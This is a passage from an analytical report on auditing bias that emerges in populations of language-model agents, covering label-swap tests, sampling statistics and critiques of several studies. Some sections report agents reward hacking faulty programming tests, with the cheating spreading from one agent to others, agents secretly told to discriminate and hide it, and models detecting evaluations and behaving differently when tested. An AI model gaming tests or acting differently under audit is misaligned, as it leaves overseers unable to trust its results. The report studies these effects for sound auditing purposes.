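They point out that this success was to be expected. Each agent's choice depended only on the post and two numbers, and they had measured its response to all of them. The same is true of the naming game, where an agent sees only its last few interactions and not the group's size, so one table works for three agents or a million. If the prompt mentioned the group's size, each size could need its own table.

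The number of memory states also grows very quickly. With W words instead of two, each interaction has W² possible outcomes:

| Words | Interactions remembered | Memory states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1,365 |
| 2 | 10 | about 1.4 million |
| 10 | 5 | about 10 billion |

The last row matches the ten-letter version of the original experiment, so a complete test was already impractical there. Free text makes the number of possible histories practically unlimited, and tools add search and database results to those histories. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Neutral agents still developed biases, which still grew with group size, but the researchers could study fewer sizes and have not yet determined whether reversals occur.

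A table also applies only to the prompt used to measure it. De Nobili and colleagues note that rewording the question in their naming game could shift the rates they measured. A change of temperature is easier to handle when the model's scores for each word are available, because an auditor can calculate the new probabilities from them without further queries. If a model picks one of two words with probability 0.8 at a temperature of 1, it picks that word with probability 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5.

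Populations that mix different models are harder to judge. If the agents exchange only single words, the auditor could make one table per model and simulate the agents' interactions, which adds little work. But Flint and colleagues simulated only copies of one model. Minegishi and colleagues did mix models, but they leave open whether measurements made outside the population can show which model will steer it. If the agents exchange sentences, the auditor also has to test each model on the others' writing.

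When a complete table is impossible, researchers can fit a statistical model of the agent to a sample of its behaviour. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, did this with groups of 32 agents that had personas and exchanged written messages for eight rounds. Given only the agents' initial opinions, the model predicted how opinions would change on new questions and on kinds of network not used to fit it. It also approximately reproduced the mix of group outcomes. This is impressive for free text, but the model was fitted to opinion changes in thousands of interacting groups, so an auditor would have to run populations before using this method.

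A good stand-in for one agent may also be a poor guide to the group. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these runs. Information about neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings, but whether it improved the group forecast depended on the questions and networks. The paper also gives a standard bound on the group error. If the stand-in assigns 52% to a choice whose true probability is 50%, for each of 32 agents in each of eight rounds, the bound guarantees only that its forecast of a group share is off by at most 32 percentage points. The real error may be much smaller, but only a comparison with live populations can establish that.

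The practical case for testing populations of realistic agents is strong, even though the stated reason is often wrong. Single-agent tests could reveal the bias in principle, but an auditor can't cover enough situations or be sure they have recorded everything that affects the agent's choice.

### Swapping the labels

A much smaller test can still catch many biases. The tester gives an agent a short history, records its choices, then swaps the two labels throughout the history and asks again. If the agent treats the labels alike, its choices should swap too. Flint and colleagues don't propose this test, but it checks the symmetry condition above one memory at a time. The options should again appear in random order.

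The test would have worked on Llama 3.1, which appeared neutral in 10,000 first choices between Q and M. Its responses to a history of two failed matches differed by about 40 percentage points from its responses to the same history with Q and M swapped. A hundred answers to each version would normally be plenty to detect a gap that large.

There are 20 histories of one or two interactions, which form ten mirror-image pairs. Asking 100 times about each history takes 2,000 queries, a fifth as many as the first-choice test used. With ten comparisons at the usual 5% level, an even-handed agent would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one, so the auditor should set a stricter threshold, such as 0.5% for each pair. Covering all histories of up to five interactions would require testing 682 pairs.

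If an agent passed exactly in every memory state, no population of such agents could consistently favour one label, whatever its size or network, as long as the starting point and the rules favoured neither. The same would be true of a mixed population if every model in it passed exactly. A real test can't show that an agent passes exactly. With 100 answers per history, it can easily miss a gap of ten percentage points, and a large population can amplify a much smaller gap. Even if every agent passed exactly, a single run could still settle on one label by chance.

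An agent can also fail the test when the population has no collective bias, because asymmetries in different memory states can cancel out or occur in states that agents rarely reach. But after a failure, the auditor knows which histories to examine and that the population is worth running.

The swap also works on agents that write to each other, though less cleanly. An auditor could take a transcript in which agents discuss whether Jane or John should lead a project, exchange the names and pronouns, and see whether the next agent's recommendation changes. Names can signal age and class as well as sex, so the auditor should try several pairs. If an earlier agent called John "decisive" and Jane "supportive" because of their names, the swapped transcript will call Jane "decisive" and John "supportive". The swap therefore tests how the next agent responds to the names, but not how the descriptions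 came to differ.

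## Does it happen in tasks that affect people?

Groups of agents can widen the gap between men and women in tasks such as credit scoring, but they can also narrow it. None of the published experiments closest to such decisions shows a consistent bias against women or an ethnic group emerging among agents that were neutral when tested alone. Most start with agents that are already biased, and some are too small to tell whether the bias really changed.

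### Teams that judge income and credit

Madigan and colleagues, most of whom work for the payments company Visa, tested ten models on two public datasets. In the income task, the models predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the credit task, they predicted whether each of 763 customers of a German bank was a high credit risk.

Each model first answered alone. The researchers then formed 12 teams for the income task and 8 for the credit task, nearly all with three different models. In the "memory" format, agents saw one another's answers and suggested refinements. In "collective refinement", each agent wrote a draft alone before seeing the others' drafts. A discussion ended when all agents agreed, which they almost always did within five rounds.

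The main measure was the accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of men and women that a system classifies correctly. The best-known example comes from the income task. The last column adds the equal opportunity difference, which here is the same gap measured only among people who earn over $50,000.

| | Accuracy gap | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0.109 | 0.131 |
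| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.108 | 0.069 |
| Mistral Nemo alone | 0.115 | 0.151 |
| Team, memory | 0.133 | 0.003 |
| Team, collective refinement | 0.136 | 0.147 |

In both formats, the team had a larger accuracy gap than any of its members, which Madigan and colleagues call emergent bias. But all three members already had a gap, so the discussion at most amplified it. By the other measure, the memory team had almost no bias left.

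An accuracy gap is also weak evidence of unfair treatment in this task. In the full dataset, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A program that predicted that no one earns more than $50,000 would be correct for about 70% of the men and 89% of the women. Its accuracy gap would be 0.19, although it gives everyone the same answer.

### How much of the change is noise?

The rise from 0.115 to about 0.135 could easily be chance. Madigan and colleagues give no error bars and don't report how many of the 488 people were women. If the proportion matches the full dataset, there were about 163 women and 325 men. With an overall accuracy of about 80%, a gap of 0.11 means that a model was right about roughly 87.5% of the women and 76.5% of the men. The standard error of the gap, which is its typical random error, is then:

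√(0.765 × 0.235 / 325 + 0.875 × 0.125 / 163) ≈ 0.035

A gap of 0.11 is about three standard errors from zero, so the members' gaps are probably real. But a rise of 0.02 could be chance, since only three or four more correct answers about women, or six or seven more mistakes about men, would produce it.

If the team and the member had judged different people, the standard error of the change would be about 0.05. They judged the same people, so an auditor can pair their answers, and the error is smaller. Anyone whom both classify correctly, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the change. If d is the share of people for whom exactly one of the two is right, the standard error of the change is roughly:

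√(d / 325 + d / 163)

The standard error is 0.021 when d is 5% and 0.030 when d is 10%. A rise of 0.02 would reach two standard errors only if d were about 1%, or five people out of 488. Madigan and colleagues don't report d, but three models that discuss their answers probably change them for more than five people. With d at 5%, reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

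The equal opportunity difference is even less certain. Probably only about 18 of the women earned over $50,000, so each one moves the women's rate by more than five percentage points. That gap may have nearly disappeared by luck too.

### The tenfold increase

Madigan and colleagues also compared every team with each of its members, using the relative change:

(team's gap − member's gap) / member's gap

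The median change in the accuracy gap was −3% for income and −8% for credit, so a typical team was a little less biased than a typical member. But the changes had a long tail of increases, the largest about tenfold.

The tenfold case concerns precision, the share of the people predicted to earn over $50,000 who really do. Grok 4 alone had a precision gap of only 0.023 between men and women, while its team had a gap of 0.256, eleven times as large. But Claude Sonnet 4, another member of that team, had a gap of 0.277 alone, so the team's gap was slightly smaller than that of one of its own members. The increase over Grok 4 looks dramatic because Grok 4's gap was close to zero, and dividing by such a small number makes almost any change look large.

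The summary figures for the tail on the credit task also contain an error. The 99th percentile of the change in the precision gap is listed as +414%, but the largest increase in the full results for that task is 48%, from 0.069 to 0.102.

Comparing a team's gap with the range of its members' gaps is more informative. The full results list 37 accuracy gaps for teams, counting each discussion format separately. Of these, 23 lie within the members' range, 11 are smaller than the gap of the team's least biased member, and three are larger than the gap of its most biased member. All three come from the income task.

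Many of these differences, including the reductions, are also within sampling error. The study gives good reason to measure a team's gap directly, because it could fall anywhere within the range of its members' gaps or somewhat outside it. The study is much weaker evidence that discussion tends to make such decisions more biased.

### Planting a bias in a pipeline

An experimenter can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting a bias of known direction. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which students would fail a course. They secretly instructed some agents to favour girls or boys in borderline cases and not to mention the instruction. The researchers tested the agents on a fifth of each of two datasets, which covered 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese.

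Their full pipeline has three agents and one conventional statistical model:

1. An explanation agent summarises the patterns in the data.
2. A prediction agent uses the summary to estimate each student's risk of failing.
3. The statistical model makes its own estimate, which no instruction can influence.
4. If the two predictions agree, the pipeline uses the statistical model's. If they disagree, a judge agent decides.

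To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues introduce Favor Bias Strength. Let b be the predicted failure rate of a group without the instruction and r the rate with it. With f for the favoured group and u for the other:

FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_u − b_u)

Suppose the instruction lowers the predicted failure rate from 40% to 30% for girls and raises it from 35% to 40% for boys. The FBS is then 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Rearranging the formula shows that this is the change in the demographic parity difference, with a sign that shows whether the change went in the intended direction, so a gap that already existed in the data cancels out.

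Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias of the whole can exceed the sum of the biases of its parts. These are the results for mathematics students when the instruction favoured girls:

| Model | One instructed agent, no pipeline | Pipeline: sum of the effects of instructing each agent separately | Pipeline: all three agents instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
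| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.296 | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

For Gemini 3, the combined effect is nearly twice the sum of the separate effects, and the difference is far larger than the reported errors. For GPT-5.4, the combined effect is also larger than the sum, but by less than the likely error. For the other three models, it is smaller than the sum. Excess bias is therefore clear for only one model on one dataset.

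The pipeline's design explains how the excess can arise. A biased prediction agent has little effect alone because a fair judge can overrule it whenever the agent disagrees with the statistical model, and a biased judge has little effect alone because few cases reach it. When both are biased, the prediction agent creates more disagreements and the judge settles them in favour of girls.

The results in the first column are more reassuring. For four of the five models, the pipeline with all its agents instructed was less biased than a single instructed agent working alone. When only the prediction agent was instructed, adding the statistical model and the judge to a simpler pipeline cut the average effect by 74%. The statistical model presumably accounts for much of that reduction, so this doesn't show that agents correct one another.

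All of these agents had instructions to discriminate, so the experiment measures how a bias passes through a system, not whether a new one appears. Wu and colleagues used a fixed sequence of agents, while *Corrupting Ties* (2026) studies bias injection in networks of different shapes.

### Small leans in a chain of agents

An experiment can also start from any small bias a model already has. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) gave agents 70 scenarios, each with three people who differed in age, sex and race. Each agent divided 100% of its preference among the three and gave its reasons, which the next agent saw before making its own division.

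With three options, the measure of inequality is the highest probability minus the lowest. If one agent answers 60%, 20% and 20% and the next answers 70%, 20% and 10%, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. In chains of four identical agents, the average score rose at each step for the eight models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Giving the agents different professions or roles didn't stop the overall rise, although an agent told to reflect on the earlier answers temporarily lowered the score for some models.

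Li and colleagues describe this as amplification even when the individual agents are neutral. But they report each score as a multiple of the first agent's, which would be impossible if that agent had no bias. As with the tenfold increase in precision, a large multiple may reflect a tiny starting value. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar ratio for questions that invite stereotypes. It divides the number of stereotyped answers in a later round by the number at the start, so going from two to six gives a ratio of three whether the agents answered 10 questions or 1,000.

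A rising score also does not necessarily mean that any group is harmed. If the chain grew more confident about a woman in one scenario and a man in the next, the average score would rise even though the chain favoured neither sex overall. However, Li and colleagues report that their systems tended to prefer younger people, women and Black people, so at least part of the bias was in a consistent direction.

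### Stereotypes about numbered workers

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2025) comes closest to showing a bias created from nothing in a work setting. Guo and Xu simulated a workplace of identical agents with numbers instead of names. A program assigned jobs such as manager or janitor at random, and every agent had the same 80% chance of success at every job. The agents saw the results, talked to one another and then judged who suited which job.

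Within a single run, the agents came to link particular workers with particular jobs, and association scores reached 0.8 to 1.0. Across runs, the links were spread almost evenly, so no worker's number was consistently favoured. This matches the case where chance tips neutral agents one way or another. But when the researchers gave the workers ages, sexes and physical descriptions, consistent stereotypes appeared across runs.

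In some runs, another agent then took over as boss and assigned jobs using the record of past work. The researchers' index of job stereotyping averaged about 0.9 with a boss and 0.7 with random assignment. A boss like this could harm workers, because someone who happened to start as a janitor might keep getting that job.

These results call for caution because the agents had to say who suited which job with only a random record as evidence, so almost any answer would count as an association. Guo and Xu also used a language model to decide whether stereotypes were present, but it found them in 99% to 100% of runs, so this test can't distinguish much. "Worker 3" is also not a protected group, so the experiment shows arbitrary treatment of individuals but not discrimination by sex or ethnicity.

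### Opinions that outlast their cause

Two studies of opinion show how a larger population responds to pressure and to its own structure, which a study of three-agent teams can't show. De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of 50 ordinary agents running on Gemma 3 27B by adding stubborn agents, which never change their opinion. When they added 35 that always supported "biological sex classification" over "gender self-identification", the ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the stubborn ones were removed. But after they added and removed 225 stubborn opponents of renewable energy, the group went back to supporting it. Removing the source of a bias can therefore leave the bias in place, depending on the subject.

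In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, 100 agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The experimenters varied how often agents met others who shared their opinion. When opinions were evenly split at the start, agents running on a small Llama model moved towards "yes", and did so faster when they often met agents who disagreed. Agents running on a small Gemma model hardly moved. When they also learned how their neighbours' opinions were distributed, many did move, unless their neighbours were mostly like-minded.

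An opinion about a ship doesn't help or harm anyone, but the lesson for an audit of hiring agents is that telling each agent how the others voted could change the outcome, even if the models and applicants stay the same.

### Cheating spreads too

A population of agents can also settle on a harmful habit unrelated to sex or ethnicity. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking on programming tasks, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Every problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to trick the test and to report any task they couldn't complete.

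Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and wrote down the designs and predictions beforehand. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because accepted cheats are more likely to appear on problems where agents tend to cheat anyway. In another experiment, Vaid controlled the record. When the models saw one accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

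Much of the 44% comes from one sentence that told agents the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record but not the sentence. A rule that appears to permit cheating can therefore be enough to prompt the first cheat, without a bad example from another agent.

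Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A warning in the team's chat worked much better, unless the system had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the first problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

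Vaid concludes that tests of isolated agents miss this behaviour. That is true when the record is empty, but many of his own experiments tested a single live agent by showing it a record he had prepared. An auditor could test for discrimination the same way, by showing a lending agent a colleague's unjustified refusal of a woman, marked as approved by a manager, and checking whether the agent refuses similar women. Vaid tested only programming, so approved discrimination may not spread as easily as approved cheating.

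### Created, amplified or reduced

An experiment can show that interaction created a bias against a protected group only if each agent passes a sensitive bias test alone, the agents make decisions about people, and the resulting disparity disadvantages the same group across runs. Each existing finding fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

| Study | What interaction did | What limits the finding |
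|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Created a consistent preference | The choices were letters |
| Guo and Xu | Created job stereotypes within each run | No protected group, and no consistent direction |
| Okawa | Amplified a weak lean in assigning duties to Jane or John | The lean existed at the start |
| Li and colleagues | Amplified small leans | Scores are multiples of the first agent's lean |
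| Vaid | Amplified cheating | Programming tasks only |
| Wu and colleagues | Amplified a planted bias beyond its parts in Gemini 3, and reduced it in most other comparisons with a lone agent | The agents had instructions to discriminate |
| Madigan and colleagues | Amplified the accuracy gap in 3 team results and reduced it in 11, relative to the range of the members | Many of the changes are within sampling error |

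These are all experiments or simulations. None measures agents that a bank, employer or hospital uses to make real decisions, so they can't show how common these effects are in practice.

The missing experiment is feasible because some agents are close to neutral when making decisions about people. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models, using files that differed only in the person's name. Where they found a consistent effect in hiring, white men's names scored lowest, and the effect was at most about a third of the ordinary variation between repeated answers. In one condition they asked for a discussion between an advocate and a sceptic, but a single model played both parts in one reply. Giving those parts to separate agents, and running them together many times on the same files, would test whether their interaction creates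 a disparity that neither agent shows alone.

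## How can an auditor detect the bias in a population?

An auditor can detect a collective bias by running the same agents on the same cases with and without interaction, then comparing the results. Each condition needs many complete runs, often more than the 40 that Ashery and colleagues used. A population already in use is much harder to audit, because nobody can return it to its starting state to see what else might have happened.

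### Comparing agents with and without interaction

Many evaluations of agent groups don't test a single agent for comparison. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied failures that a single agent could also have, but only six tested a single agent for comparison. The review is about attacks, but without the same test in a discrimination audit, an auditor couldn't tell whether a group's bias came from interaction or was already present in its members.

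Yang and colleagues classify such failures by what happens when the researcher removes the interaction. An inherited failure stays about the same, an amplified one shrinks, and a composition-induced one disappears. For a discrimination audit, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose the bias measure, and the size of gap that would matter, before seeing any results.
2. Test each agent alone, both with an empty memory and after short histories.
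3. Run all the agents on the same cases without letting them communicate, and combine their decisions by the usual rule.
4. Run them again with interaction.
5. Swap the group labels in the cases and repeat both kinds of run.
6. Repeat the comparison with other group sizes and networks.

Choosing the measure first matters because different measures can give conflicting results. One of the teams that Madigan and colleagues tested had a larger accuracy gap than any of its members but almost no equal opportunity gap. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing both results could have reported either one.

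The auditor needs the runs without communication because combining decisions can create a gap by itself, as it did with the two screeners who never spoke. Suppose three hiring agents vote on each applicant. The gap in approval rates between men and women averages 0.01 when the agents decide alone. The group's gap is 0.04 when they vote without talking and 0.12 when they talk first. The voting rule accounts for 0.03 of the group's final gap and the discussion for 0.08.

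Discussion also lets each agent answer again, which could change its decisions even if its colleagues had no influence. To check for this, the auditor can have agents working alone revise their own answers for the same number of rounds.

The temperature has to match as well. If an agent picks John over Jane 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it picks him 98% of the time at 0.1. Ten copies of that agent would nearly all agree at the lower temperature without communicating. Some of the near-unanimity that Okawa found at low temperatures would therefore have occurred without interaction. Her agents gave their first answers independently, so the change after the first round is a better measure of the effect of interaction.

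Swapping labels works on a whole population much as it does on one agent. Let D be the gap with the original files, and D′ the gap after the auditor exchanges the male and female labels on all of them. If the labels and the rest of the files contribute separately, then:

part due to the labels = (D − D′) / 2

part due to everything else = (D + D′) / 2

With D = 0.12 and D′ = −0.08, the labels account for 0.10 and other differences between the files for 0.02.

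De Nobili swapped "yes" and "no" in this way in his grids of agents. On a scale from −1 to +1, a Llama population's average answer moved from about +0.8 to −0.8, so the preference followed the words. A Mistral population's average moved only from about +1.0 to −0.5. By the formula, 0.75 of its preference followed the words and 0.25 did not. This split is approximate because the scale stops at 1, but it shows that averaging over both labellings may not cancel a bias completely.

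An auditor should vary the group's size and network because either can change the direction of a bias. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* adds two more features to vary: how unequal the opposing camps are at the start and how often agents meet others like themselves.

### Why the run is the unit of evidence

Decisions from the same run are not independent, since each agent may be responding to the others. Let ρ measure how closely two decisions in a run resemble each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for always the same. With R runs of n decisions each, the number of independent decisions that would carry as much information is:

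R × n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten runs of 100 decisions amount to 1,000 independent decisions if ρ is 0, but only about 20 if ρ is 0.5, and 10 if ρ is 1. Similarly, the 3,072 agents in Vaid's study of cheating come from only 12 separate networks of 256 agents each.

The safest approach is to calculate one gap per run, with its sign, and treat those gaps as the data. Suppose an auditor makes 40 runs, each with 200 male and 200 female applicants, of whom about half succeed. If the decisions were independent, chance would make the gap vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.05:

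√(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05

Now suppose the gaps average 0.03 in favour of men and have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average is 0.20/√40 = 0.032, so the auditor has no good evidence that the population favours men overall. An auditor who pooled all 16,000 decisions as if they were independent would calculate a standard error of 0.008 and wrongly conclude that the population favours men.

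The spread across runs is four times what independent decisions would produce, so individual runs often favour one sex strongly, though not always the same one.

Okawa mostly reports the size of a group's final preference without its direction, so a population that always assigns management to John gets the same score as one that chooses John in half the runs and Jane in the other half. The score is also above zero for agents with no preference. If 11 agents each flip a fair coin, the difference between the two camps averages about 25% of the group.

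### How many runs are enough?

In the simplest audit, each run ends with one of two options winning, and the auditor tests whether the wins are more lopsided than fair coin tosses would likely be. In 40 tosses of a fair coin, the chance that either side comes up at least 27 times is about 3.8%, and the chance of at least 26 is about 8%. At the usual 5% level, an auditor with 40 runs therefore needs a split of at least 27 to 13 to conclude that the population is biased.

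A real bias can easily fail to produce such a split:

| True share of runs won by the favoured option | Chance of detecting the bias in 40 runs | Runs needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 8% | about 780 |
| 60% | 21% | about 200 |
| 70% | 70% | about 50 |
| 80% | 98% | about 20 |

Tests of single agents are far more sensitive than tests of populations. With 10,000 answers, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting an agent that chooses one letter 51.4% of the time. With 40 runs, the auditor has the same chance only if the population favours one letter about 72% of the time. If an experiment applies the 5% standard to both, a population can therefore have a much larger bias than an agent and still be classed as neutral.

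The population test takes more computing than the single-agent test, but that doesn't explain its extra sensitivity. If a naming game takes 15 rounds of 24 interactions, with two choices in each interaction, then 40 runs require 28,800 choices. That is nearly three times as many as in the single-agent test, but it yields only 40 observations instead of 10,000.

Larger groups can make a bias easier to detect. Flint and colleagues found a preference for "African" over "White" in GPT-4o populations. An auditor who ran groups of three 40 times would miss this preference about four times out of five. In groups of 100, "African" nearly always wins, so six runs would usually be enough. If neither word were favored, all six runs would end the same way only about 3% of the time.

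### Showing that a population is not biased

Failing to detect a bias is weak evidence that none exists. In Claude's populations, M won 26 times and Q won 14. The 95% confidence interval for M's true share of wins is about 48% to 79%, which is consistent with either no bias or a large one.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test presumes that the bias is unacceptably large unless the data show otherwise. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest acceptable bias, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose there are two options and the margin is ten percentage points, so each option must win between 40% and 60% of runs. The auditor tests separately whether an option's true share is above 40% and whether it is below 60%, each at the 5% level. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for that share lies between 40% and 60%.

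Forty runs are too few to pass this test, because even a 20–20 split gives an interval from about 37% to 63%. If the population is even-handed, the auditor needs a little over 200 runs for an 80% chance of showing it, or about 850 if the margin is five points.

For gaps in approval rates, the number of runs needed depends on how much the runs differ. With a margin of 0.02 and no true average gap, an 80% chance of passing takes about 54 runs if the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, but nearly 860 if it is 0.20. Statistics cannot determine whether 0.02 is the right margin, so the auditor has to justify it by the harm that a gap of that size would do.

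Runs that favour opposite sexes can cancel out in an average, so the auditor also needs a limit for single runs, such as a gap of 0.10 in either direction. If none of 40 runs exceeds the limit, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 7% of future runs would exceed it, provided the conditions stay the same.

### Separating a lean from the pull of others

Once an auditor has found a bias, a simple model can help separate what the agents prefer from how strongly they follow one another. Let m be the share of agents choosing John minus the share choosing Jane. The group settles where:

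m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

This is the curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to individual opinions, with J, the pull of the other agents, added. As before, h is an agent's own lean, here towards John. β is higher when choices are less random, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1, when everyone chooses Jane, and +1, when everyone chooses John.

When agents have no lean (h = 0) and a strong pull (βJ = 1.5), a small early lead grows. If John gets a lead of m = 0.10 by chance, the next value of m is tanh(1.5 × 0.10) = 0.15. Repeating the calculation gives 0.22, then 0.32, until m settles near 0.86, where 93% of agents choose John. If Jane has the early lead, m settles near −0.86 instead. When βJ is below 1 and there is no lean, early leads shrink and the group returns to an even split.

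Agents that ignore one another could also end up at 0.86 if each had a lean of βh = 1.29, meaning it would choose John 93% of the time when alone. Because the final result is the same in both cases, an auditor has to test how agents respond to different majorities.

That takes a few queries. If P is the probability that an agent chooses John, the formula can be rewritten as a straight line:

½ ln(P / (1 − P)) = βh + βJ × m

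Suppose an agent chooses John 60% of the time when its colleagues are evenly split, 90% when they all chose John, and 20% when they all chose Jane. The left side equals 0.20, 1.10 and −0.69 in these three cases, so the lean βh is 0.20 and the pull βJ is 0.90. A large group of such agents would settle at about m = 0.66, which means interaction would raise the share choosing John from 60% to 83%.

Okawa fitted a version of this model to debates in which agents assigned duties to a woman or a man, using how the group's answers changed from one round to the next. Llama models and the base versions of Qwen had little gender lean but followed other agents. DeepSeek followed others most strongly and also had a gender lean. For GPT models, the fitted pull was negative. In the equation, this means moving away from the majority, but Okawa interprets it more cautiously as weak conformity.

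Okawa also used values fitted to groups of three identical agents to predict how groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek would behave. As she varied an artificial bias, the final value of m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones, close to the prediction. Mixing models weakened the consensus because they did not all respond in the same way.

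De Nobili's method needs only a log of what each agent saw and what it answered next. For Llama at the lowest temperature, he estimated a lean of about 2.8 towards one word and a pull of about 0.35 from each neighbour, and concluded that the lean was nearly ten times stronger. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because each agent had four neighbours, whose combined pull when they agree is 1.4, or half the lean. Even if all four chose the other word, the agent would still pick its preferred word about 94% of the time at these values.

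The model assumes that an agent's lean is fixed and that only the current majority matters. The Llama 3.1 agents that chose between Q and M do not fit these assumptions, because their lean appeared only after particular sequences of disagreement. Fitting a single value of h to their behaviour would hide the cause of the bias.

It can also be hard to tell from logs of real work whether two hiring agents agree because one followed the other or because both read the same excellent application. This confusion could not arise in De Nobili's grid, where an agent saw only its neighbours' answers. To separate these causes in real files, the auditor should take one application and randomly vary the colleagues' votes shown with it.

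### Agents that suspect a test

All of these comparisons depend on agents behaving in an audit as they do at work, which is becoming harder to assume. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as US models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) finds more generally that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

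A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, so the size and direction of the effect matter more than whether the model noticed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but said little about how the model's behaviour changed.

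The best evidence on the effect comes from OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' choices in safety tests with comparable choices in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

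One newer model may be more sensitive. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that added one line to a task on which models tend to cheat. The line described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with the line added, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at the objective, which may partly explain the difference from Hsu and Arnesen's result.

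These studies concern safety tests and cheating, but the purpose of a discrimination audit is often especially obvious. An agent that sees two applications identical except for the names Jane and John could easily guess that the auditor is checking for sex discrimination. Each run should therefore contain only one version of each application, mixed in with ordinary applications. The auditor can also repeat some runs with an added line saying that the exercise checks for sex discrimination. If the gap between the results for men and women shrinks, the agents' behaviour depends on what they think the test is for, and the gap in real use may differ from the one in the audit.

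Interaction could make this worse because a discussion gives agents more clues, and if one agent writes that the task looks like a test, the others will read it. Runs with interaction may then differ from runs without it partly because more agents suspect a test. Searching the transcripts for such remarks would catch some cases, but not suspicions that agents never write down.

### When there is only one population

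An auditor can avoid artificial tests by studying a population already at work and measuring, sometimes very precisely, how it treats men and women today. But this gives the auditor only one run, which isn't enough to tell whether the population would have favoured the same group if it had started again.

What the auditor can do next depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

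| Who governs the agents | What an auditor could arrange |
|---|---|
| One organisation governs all of them | Copy the agents, clear their memories and run them again on past cases |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | Divide the population or vary what agents see, if the rules allow it |
| No central authority, as on the open internet | Send in test cases or test agents, and observe |

An auditor can copy AI agents and restart them with their memories erased, which is impossible with the people in a labour market. If the owner has kept the necessary records, the auditor can apply the whole procedure to the copies. But if agents from other organisations take part, the auditor can copy only some of the population.

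The operator could also divide the live population, for example by splitting 240 agents into 12 groups of 20 and stopping messages between the groups. The auditor could then compare the groups. But if the agents keep their memories, every group starts with whatever habits the whole population had formed, so the comparison shows whether a bias lasts, not how it began. Groups of 20 may also behave differently from a population of 240.

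The operator can instead change what randomly chosen agents see, for example by hiding applicants' names from them. But agents that still see the names may learn from those that don't. Statisticians call this interference. It also affects vaccine trials, where unvaccinated people benefit because their vaccinated neighbours are less likely to infect them.

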